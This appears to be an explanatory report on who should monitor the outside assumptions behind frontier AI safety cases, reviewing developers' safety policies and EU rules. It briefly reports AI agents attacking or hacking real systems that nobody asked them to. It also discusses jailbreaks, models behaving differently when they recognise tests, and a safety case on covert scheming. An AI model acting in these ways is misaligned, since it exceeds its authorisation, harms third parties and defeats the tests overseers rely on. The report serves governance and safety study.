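# Who Should Monitor the Outside Assumptions Behind AI Safety Cases

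## What are the external premises of a safety case, and what does monitoring them involve?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and it has since spread to aerospace, car-making and health care. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), now refer to safety cases in their published safety policies.

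In a safety case, a developer has to show some things about the model itself, such as what it can do and which requests it refuses, and others about the outside world, such as what rival models can do, how skilled attackers are, and how well their targets defend themselves. The outside facts can change while the model stays the same. A case that was sound in March may therefore be unsound by September, and the developer's old test results won't show this. Someone has to notice the change and act on it, and it is not obvious that the developer should do both.

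### One claim and what it rests on

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills a thousand or more people. The evidence includes test results and expert judgements, and the arguments connect that evidence to the objective. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds, including its assumptions.

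*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant. It claims that the assistant, with its safeguards on, adds less than a threshold T to the expected harm from one class of large-scale misuse. The developer recruits a red team to attack the safeguards and records how long each member takes to get harmful requests answered. A quantitative model uses those times to estimate how far the safeguards would deter or defeat real attackers. The developer then takes the resulting risk and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. The claim holds if the difference is below T both today and in a forecast one month ahead. The month stands for however long the developer needs to spot a growing risk and correct it.

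This argument depends on several premises. Some are about the model or the company: the safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones real users meet, and staff will fix a problem within the month. The developer can make these true itself and check them in its own records. Others are external premises, which are statements about the world outside the model and its developer that must be true for the case to hold. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attackers who matter are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and that the red team is more competent than these attackers. They also need an estimate of the risk that exists without the assistant. The developer cannot keep these assumptions or this estimate accurate through its own diligence.

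Whether a premise is external depends on whose safety case it is. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drew up a case for a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They separate the system the firm vouches for from an environment that the case "relies on but doesn't assure". This environment includes the internet, the legal and regulatory setting, and the underlying Gemini 2.5 model as Google supplies it, although the model would be internal to Google's own safety case.

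### Five kinds of external premise

The external premises in AI safety cases mostly concern five things: the abilities of other available models, attackers' skill and tools, the strength of society's defences, the validity of test methods, and competitors' safeguards.

Other models matter because developers often argue from marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an openly released model adds little risk if it repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also warns that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm the release could do later. Suppose a model can write malicious code for a novice but cannot find a way into a network, and its developer argues that no freely available model can find one either. Six months later, another company publishes a model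 that can. An attacker can now use both models to do what neither made possible alone, even though the first model has not changed.

In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, a stronger rival raises the risk that exists anyway, so the share the developer attributes to its own assistant may shrink. The safety case can then look better as the world gets more dangerous. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs undetected. They also find that developers use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or competitors' models. The outside facts that need watching depend on which baseline the developer chooses.

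What attackers can do also changes. A universal jailbreak is a method for converting any question the model would refuse into one it will answer as if it had no safeguards. An expert may need weeks to find one, but a novice can copy it quickly once somebody posts or sells it. The hours the red team spent then no longer measure the effort an attack takes, which is why the red team in the example keeps searching black markets and social media after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that new lines of attack, or better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), can call for new safeguards even when the model's own capabilities stay the same. A premise about attackers can also be too vague to test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points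 out that companies' risk thresholds often leave it unclear whether the assumed attacker is a novice or an expert. When they do, no news about attackers can clearly contradict them.

The imaginary assistant's safety case depends on society's defences to make account bans work. The developer bans users who keep making suspicious requests and relies on an identity check, such as a government login service, to stop them from opening new accounts. If stolen identities become cheap, an attacker who used to need days to get around a ban will need only minutes. A safety case about cyberattacks can also depend on how quickly hospitals or power companies fix known flaws in their software.

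The validity of test methods is an external premise even though the developer runs the tests. Whether a test measures what people think it measures is a question for the whole field, and outsiders may be the ones to answer it. A developer might argue that its model cannot carry out a certain attack because it failed a test of that attack. Ziosi and colleagues note that such tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. If someone then publishes better tools, the same model might pass. Buhl and colleagues plan for this in their sketch of a case by adding a buffer, part of it equal to a year of expected gains from better scaffolding and prompting. When real gains use up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. This is sensible, but it works only if someone measures the gains. Frontier models can also increasingly distinguish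 tests from real use. If researchers showed that one family of models behaves better when it recognises a test, every earlier case resting on those tests would lose some of its evidence at once.

A safety case can fail because a competitor improves its safeguards. Suppose a developer justifies light filters by arguing that anyone its model refused would get the same help from a rival's equally capable model. If the rival then tightens its filters, the developer's unchanged model becomes the easiest route to the harm. It is also dangerous when competitors weaken their safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. This could let standards weaken collectively, because each company can accurately point to the others' laxity.

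### The six monitoring tasks

Monitoring a premise consists of six tasks. Each needs an owner, the person or body answerable for that task and that premise. The table uses the example premise that no freely available model can guide a novice through breaking into a company network.

| Task | What it involves here | Who is well placed to own it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the premise | Writing it into the case in terms precise enough to turn out false | The developer, who knows what the argument needs; an outside reviewer can add what the developer missed |
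| Watching it | Following new releases and testing them | A body that tests many companies' models |
| Judging whether it still holds | Deciding whether a given result amounts to guiding a novice | People who know how intrusions work and have no stake in the answer |
| Telling those who rely on it | Warning every developer and customer whose case contains the premise | Whoever knows which cases contain it, or can publish to all |
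| Revising the case and acting | Rewriting the argument, tightening safeguards or restricting access | The developer, who controls the model; a regulator may be able to compel it |
| Checking that all this was done | Comparing the record with what each owner had promised | Someone who owns none of the other five tasks |

Having one party monitor all six would be simpler, and the developer is the obvious candidate, but developers may not state their premises clearly in the first place. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders who worked about a day a week for three months. They examined Google DeepMind's published case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. The reviewers could not tell what, if anything, DeepMind assumed about the world outside the company.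 They also warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can affect developers who write their own cases. That concern applies at least as strongly when developers judge whether an inconvenient premise has failed.

One good test of a newly released model could serve every developer whose safety case mentions such models, so it is wasteful for each of them to repeat it. Telling the people who rely on a premise that it is false can be hard, because whoever discovers this may not know them. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to reuse the Google DeepMind case for their robotics firm. The case assumed Google's own oversight of its staff and systems, which a customer does not get with the model. They recommend that developers tell customers the conditions under which a safety claim holds, as makers of components in other safety-critical industries do.

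It is clearer, by contrast, who should act. Safety engineers use the term "risk owner" for whoever decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and for a frontier model that almost has to be the developer. Others can warn the developer, press it to act or compel it to.

Four bodies outside the developers come up repeatedly in proposals for sharing the work. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models and has run a research programme on safety cases since 2024. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within the Department of Commerce, evaluates models and works with companies on voluntary standards. METR, an independent non-profit, measures what AI systems can do and has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks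 of its models.

### What the literature says about updating

Safety engineers have long held that a safety case should be maintained for as long as the system is in use. Buhl and colleagues applied this principle to frontier AI in October 2024. They wrote that after release, the developer should track indicators that bear on the claims in the case and update it at regular intervals, in response to triggers, or both. A trigger is an event or date that obliges someone to reassess the case. Their examples are a new jailbreak and a significant enhancement of the model after release. They made the developer responsible for updates, but left when and how to update, and what role a regulator should play after release, for later research.

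Two months later, Cârlan and colleagues proposed an answer called dynamic safety cases. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe it in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the approach ties individual claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, so that a change in the measurements shows which parts of the argument need attention. A management system then partly automates the revision. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a case about cyberattacks. The approach suits a claim such as "the filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests", because the developer's own logs supply the number. It suits external premises less well, because the developer's logs don't cover what a rival released last week or what jailbreaks sell for, and somebody has to produce those measurements before any system can react to them. It is also unsettled how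 such indicators should change the probability that a case is right, a question that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves to future work.

Later authors list triggers and conditions that mostly concern the product. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, despite its doubts about comparisons made at release, would have developers re-test when the training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sensibly recommends that auditors re-check each claim as often as the underlying facts change, and that a certificate state the conditions it rests on, but its examples of conditions are the model version, safety configuration and deployment route. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case include "new threat intelligence" among their triggers, along with model updates, jumps in capability and wider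 deployment. But they define the limits of a case's validity only by model version, deployment context and capability thresholds. They warn that a case without a defined way of keeping it valid "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change.

The usual substitute is an expiry date. The robotics firm's case covers three months, and Google DeepMind's covers immediate successor models within four months. A case with an expiry date lapses even if nobody has noticed a problem. But the protection is crude, because the case stays formally valid for the rest of its term even if a jailbreak appears in the first week.

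Feakins and colleagues, writing in March 2026 from the older discipline of safety engineering, think the neglect is more fundamental. They say that work on frontier AI safety cases rarely or insufficiently treats the case as a tool for the whole life of a system, from early design to retirement, and concentrates on whether the finished model passes its tests. The remedies they borrow from other industries include the hazard log, a running record of dangers that can be linked to a tracking system that assigns someone to act on each. Much of their criticism concerns the years before release, and they say little about rival models or competitors' filters. Still, external premises lack something close to a hazard log that names a person responsible for each entry.

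Lee and colleagues offer the fullest scheme in this literature for who should do what. Developers and system owners build the case and keep it current. Government assurance bodies or accredited third parties validate it, including whether its controls still work over time. Oversight organisations use a registry of validated cases to compare systems and trace changes. These roles cover revising the case, checking it and some of the work of informing others, but none includes watching the outside world. Ziosi and colleagues go through the problems in frontier AI risk management and name the actors best placed to solve each. They assign the question of baselines jointly to developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental bodies, without naming a lead. They did not treat "monitoring and review" as a separate topic, to keep the paper to a manageable size.

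## What do developers monitor, and what are their incentives?

Nobody has assigned the job of monitoring outside assumptions, so each developer decides how much of it to do and sets out its plans in a voluntary safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) specifies who approves a risk assessment and how the company's duties change with its rivals' behaviour. The policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

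### What obliges Anthropic to reassess

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a company-wide safety case is its Risk Report, a public assessment of its models' risks that it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers publicly released models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones did, as they stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The company's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the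 decision afterwards.

Anthropic must publish a new analysis between scheduled reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than the models it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish. Both triggers concern Anthropic's own models. If a competitor gave away a model that invalidated an assumption in the last report, or somebody posted a universal jailbreak, the policy would not require Anthropic to publish anything before the next scheduled report.

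The August 2026 report describes the position on 15 July and came out in mid-August, so the next may come as late as mid-February 2027, when the facts in the August report will be seven months old. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case had to forecast only one month ahead. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even the 30-day lag now "seems like quite a while", though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

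In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter deadline had led to rushed and poorer testing. This is a good reason to test a finished model less often, since a careful test keeps most of its value for six months. But the trade-off is different for external premises, because even a careful survey of what rival models can do may lose much of its value in that time.

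In its policy, Anthropic does promise to monitor one outside danger continuously. For chemical and biological weapons, it will keep using red teams, bug bounties and threat intelligence to assess the threat from jailbreaks, though it warns that it cannot make guarantees about "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also discuss whether decisions made since the last report to use a new model internally still seem reasonable in light of "noteworthy new information". This clause comes closest to requiring Anthropic to reconsider a judgement because of news, but it covers only decisions about internal use.

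Anthropic nonetheless reviewed its own test runs in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. It found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had not noticed them until events at OpenAI prompted the search. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said the review covered 141,006 runs and complained that Anthropic did not fully answer whether these three incidents are the only ones. An outside event can therefore work well as a trigger for review, but this one did so because people at Anthropic chose to act on it.

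Anthropic lists its premises more explicitly than most of the literature would lead one to expect. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out the argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, followed by four limitations. All four limitations concern what the models might be able or inclined to do, which suits an argument that is mostly about the company's own systems. But two of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers involve other organisations, since a model might undermine research at another AI developer or decisions inside a major government. How far such a model got would depend partly on how well those organisations supervise it, which Anthropic cannot observe from inside its own company.

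### A baseline fixed in 2023

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds includes an external premise and an ingenious way of keeping it fixed. The threshold covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team (for example, one with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes) could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon, but would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

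Much depends on what "otherwise" means. A team that already has other AI models may no longer need the specialist, and in that case a new model adds little. To address this, Anthropic suggests in a footnote comparing the model with "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

Because Anthropic compares each new model with a 2023 baseline, small improvements add up, and a rival's release does not change the threshold. Anthropic therefore does not need to know what its rivals can do to tell whether it has crossed the threshold. If it instead compared each model with whatever else was on the market, the 2025 model might add a little to what was available in 2024, and the 2026 model a little to that. No single model would cross the threshold, even if a team could eventually do something that had been impossible for it at the start. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as the "boiling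 frog" problem.

The fixed baseline gets harder to apply as it ages. A direct test would need a comparison group that used only 2023 models, and a tester would now struggle to find skilled people whose knowledge and habits haven't been shaped by later ones. The developer will probably have to estimate the comparison instead. Anthropic also introduces the 2023 world with "e.g.", so it could choose a different baseline. The company can change the threshold itself too, as it did in May 2026. Mowshowitz objects that the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and not other ways it might help.

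Other parts of the argument can still change despite the footnote. Once a model has crossed this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers guard it against theft at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible set of safety rules. Somebody therefore has to know who those attackers are and which governments have agreed to which rules. The answers could change within months, and the policy doesn't assign anyone to track them.

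### Marginal risk and the three competitor commitments

Facts about rivals used to matter less. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks below acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. It says that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

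This lets Anthropic argue from marginal risk under certain conditions. If it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the Risk Report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the verdict. The report must also discuss the benefits of going ahead and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can no longer approve the report by themselves, and the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve it.

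These are real constraints, because a company that uses the argument has to admit publicly that the danger is high, and two bodies can refuse. But the second constraint applies only if marginal risk plays a major role, and the policy leaves judgement calls about what its terms mean to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is one of the two people whose authority the rule restricts, yet seems to have the first say on whether it applies. The directors and trustees also depend heavily on the staff's account of the competition, unless they ask for an external review.

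Anthropic has made three further commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them use the term "highly capable" for a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress is running at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

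| Situation | What Anthropic must know about competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads: it has a highly capable model, or soon will | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
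| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine whether one of these situations has arisen, and will have to use its best judgement. It must know what its rivals have not released to know that it leads. It also needs good evidence about each rival to know that all of them are careful, so a single secretive competitor is enough to keep the second commitment from taking effect.

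The policy also requires stronger evidence to tighten Anthropic's duties than to loosen them. Facts about rivals that would tighten the duties count only when the evidence is clear or strong. To loosen them with a marginal-risk argument, the company must report "what we know" about how it compares with competitors, with no stated minimum of evidence. When the evidence is patchy, as it usually will be, the stricter commitments don't take effect, but the company can still make the marginal-risk argument. Approval by the board and the Trust partly makes up for this. Requiring strong evidence in both cases would be more even-handed.

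Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If a highly capable model is close, the first two commitments may soon depend on what Anthropic can find out about OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers.

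### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle the same points

OpenAI wrote a similar escape clause into its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The demand for rigorous confirmation is stricter than Anthropic's "what we know". The last condition sets a minimum that Anthropic's marginal-risk rules lack, though that minimum is low if the rival has almost no safeguards. The decision belonged to company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee.

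OpenAI had also fixed a baseline, the tools available in 2021. It asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help, beyond what those tools offered, in making known biological or chemical threats. Its reassessments, like Anthropic's, followed changes in its own products, such as a new frontier model, a much more capable agent or a significant change in how it deployed an existing model.

In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it did not set out specific conditions as OpenAI did. Before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level of capability, an internal governance body had to find the safety case adequate. The company could update the case later if post-release monitoring showed the need. It could therefore take outside news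 into account, but the framework did not specify which news would count.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. With scores that low, Anthropic's framework is unlikely to be the only one that lacks an outside trigger.

### What developers can see

The main argument for leaving much of the monitoring with developers is that they know how people use their models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, biological misuse and fraud. The misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), involved the stronger Fable and Mythos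 classes.

Developers can use records like these to test assumptions that would otherwise be guesses. For instance, a developer that finds skilled, well-funded groups in its logs has reason to stop assuming that only novices matter. But these records cover only the misuse that the company noticed on its own products, so they miss an attacker who downloads an open model. The strongest models are nearly absent from Anthropic's cases, perhaps because their safeguards deter attackers or because the people who misuse them are better at hiding.

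Developers also know about their own unreleased models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 without releasing it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic intends this "Model 2" for internal use only. On a test of how far a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5. If another developer's safety case assumes that no available model will reach a certain ability before spring, the best evidence for or against that assumption may be a competitor's unreleased model, which the people who wrote the case cannot examine. This is a good reason to make the leading companies share what they learn, but a weaker reason to let each company judge its own premises, since a smaller developer would be guessing.

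Developers can discover that an outside assumption is weak before they release the models that helped them find out. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Still, a safety case may well assume that attackers cannot break the encryption that banks or hospitals use, and for some of that encryption the assumption was weaker than anyone outside the companies had reason to think.

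The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government referred to the discoveries in an announcement calling for a faster move to the post-quantum standards, and the companies issued their own statement three days later. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

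In terms of the six tasks, the developers watched a premise, judged it, told a government and began to act. It is less clear whether they told everyone else who relied on the premise. The companies do not mention warning other developers, who could hardly revise their safety cases without knowing. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Keeping the methods secret is plainly prudent, but without the dates outsiders cannot check how "prompt" the report was. This was also not the kind of bad news that companies are most tempted to ignore, because a flaw in everybody's cryptography does not reflect badly on the model that finds it, and finding one is an impressive demonstration of what the model can do.

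### The news a developer would rather not find

Some outside news costs a developer money. If a new jailbreak defeats its filters, or researchers show that its tests were too easy, the developer may have to delay a product or restrict one already on sale. News that a rival's model is just as dangerous and less well guarded may instead help the developer justify releasing a product sooner or with fewer restrictions.

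Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold in Clymer and colleagues' calculation is 10, and that the expected harm is 30 with the assistant and 22 without it. The difference is 8, so the case passes. A new jailbreak then raises the harm with the assistant to 33, which makes the difference 11, and the case fails. If the company also finds a rival's unguarded model on the market, the harm without the assistant rises from 22 to 29, and the harm with it rises from 33 to 37. The difference is 8 again, so the case passes, even though the expected harm is higher than when it failed.

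A company close to its limit therefore has a reason to search for the rival's model, but only conscience and fear of being caught out give it a reason to search for the jailbreak. This can distort the result even if nobody lies, because staff may stop looking sooner when the first answers are convenient. Searching for the rival's model also takes less extra work, since a company's commercial teams already follow competitors' abilities. Under Anthropic's rules, the company has the least incentive to look for evidence that rivals have become *safer*. Such evidence can weaken a marginal-risk argument and trigger a commitment to match them, and Anthropic would have to collect strong evidence itself before that commitment applied.

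Fixed baselines limit the damage, since no discovery about a rival can change the comparison with 2023. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution is small also helps. According to Mowshowitz, the August report covers both absolute and marginal risk. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version of each Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These safeguards make it harder to hide a discovery, but they do much less to address a failure to investigate.

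In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but believes that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

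There is evidence on his side, since Anthropic has taken steps that a company that cared only for its next product would be unlikely to take. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, it rated the risk from its models as very low. It later discovered that contractors had been chatting with its models without the bioweapon filters, on platforms the report had not considered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the company disclosed the gap, changed the February rating from very low to low and said that other such problems had become more likely. In November it declared that the automated-research threshold had been met. At the end of that month, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models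 so that safety and security could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that it had also delayed training.

These episodes are evidence against the view that developers suppress whatever hurts them. But they concern problems with Anthropic's own models and controls, which it had already found or could hardly have missed. None of them shows Anthropic looking for inconvenient facts about the outside world. The Race to the Top may not do much to encourage that, because it rewards practices that recruits and journalists can see, such as publishing a long Risk Report, and they can't see whether a developer's search for jailbreaks on criminal forums is half-hearted.

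Amodei has conceded part of the critics' point, saying of Anthropic's hundreds of pages of model cards and risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reached a similar view of the February rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

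Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but came to admire them, and he finds them more candid than they had to be. He trusts the thresholds less. If a model technically crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect Anthropic or any other leading developer to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, a developer's judgment protects the public more than its written rules do, and outsiders can't check that judgment against a document. This problem is especially serious for external premises, because the written rules cover so little about them.

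The two men differ most on how much a well-meaning company can achieve. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate and points out that the company speeds up the whole field by racing to lead it. But they agree that good intentions need outside support. Amodei wants legislation that requires risk assessment, testing and auditing, in addition to companies' existing liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz also thinks liability is not enough on its own, because the "incentives do not line up."

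## What does the law require developers to re-examine?

Some of the outside support that Amodei and Mowshowitz want is already law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. All of these laws require developers to revisit documents they have already written. Only the European rules give them a reason to do so when the world changes around an unchanged model, and a developer that isn't watching for such changes could miss them.

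### Article 55 and the Code

*Article 55*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reproduces the part of the AI Act that imposes the European duties. These duties apply to developers whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must test each model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it may create across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its hardware secure.

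Article 55 sets no timetable for repeating any of this. But the duty to assess covers risks from a model's use as well as from its development and release, and people keep using models long after release, so a developer could hardly argue that one assessment satisfies the duty permanently. The duty also covers the "sources" of a risk, which could include facts about the outside world, though the article doesn't name any.

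The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the Code). Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all released downloadable models, are not listed. If the developer of a systemic-risk model doesn't sign, it must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. Since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, the Commission has been able to request information, examine models and recall them (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

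### What signatories must find out and write down

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. Under Measure 3.1, the analysis includes gathering "model-independent information", which means information that bears on the risks of several models. Suggested sources include literature reviews, expert interviews, records of past incidents, forecasts of general trends, and market analyses of what other available models can do. The signatory must take this information into account when it designs its tests, estimates the risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

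None of the other laws comes as close to requiring developers to study their rivals. Still, the methods are only examples, and the search need only be as broad and deep as is "appropriate for the systemic risk". A signatory might therefore rely on published papers and never test a rival's model.

The assessment also depends on outside facts in other ways. A signatory's testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers the signatory is worried about. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, the balance between attack and defence, and the vulnerability of the surroundings a model might affect. A signatory must also leave a safety margin for tests that underestimated the model, later gains in capability, and safeguards that people learn to get round. This margin is much like the buffer in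 Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, though the Code doesn't fix the margin's size.

The signatory then writes a Model Report, in which it explains to the EU AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. This is the closest the law comes to making a developer list its external premises. For example, a company that relied on the earlier example premise could write that its justification fails if a freely available model can guide a novice through breaking into a company network.

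A less careful company could write that its justification fails if the threat landscape changes significantly. The Code requires the risk tiers that signatories use to judge their models to be measurable, but it doesn't require this of the conditions under which a justification fails. The public may not see these conditions, because signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office receives the full document, but an outside researcher who discovers that a condition has come true may not know that it undermines a developer's justification.

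### Who has to keep looking after release

Measure 1.2 gives signatories ongoing duties. They must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date or an increase in the computing power available to the model. They must also monitor the model once it is on the market and take account of serious incidents. If the results warrant it, they must widen the assessment or repeat it in full.

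Gathering model-independent information is part of the full assessment, not this list. A signatory must carry out that assessment before release and again whenever an update to the Model Report is due. This is partly circular, because after release a signatory has no explicit duty to look for news of a rival's model until an update is due, even though such news may be what makes the update due.

Post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5 fills some of the gap. Signatories must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave), affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) and effects. For instance, they can use bug bounties and user feedback, or watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for "patterns of use". They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, usually including the version with the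 fewest safeguards, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

These methods should catch a universal jailbreak posted on a forum, because it changes what people can get out of the signatory's own model. But a competitor's release is information about the signatory's model only if one reads "effects" broadly and argues that the danger a model adds depends on which other models an attacker can combine it with.

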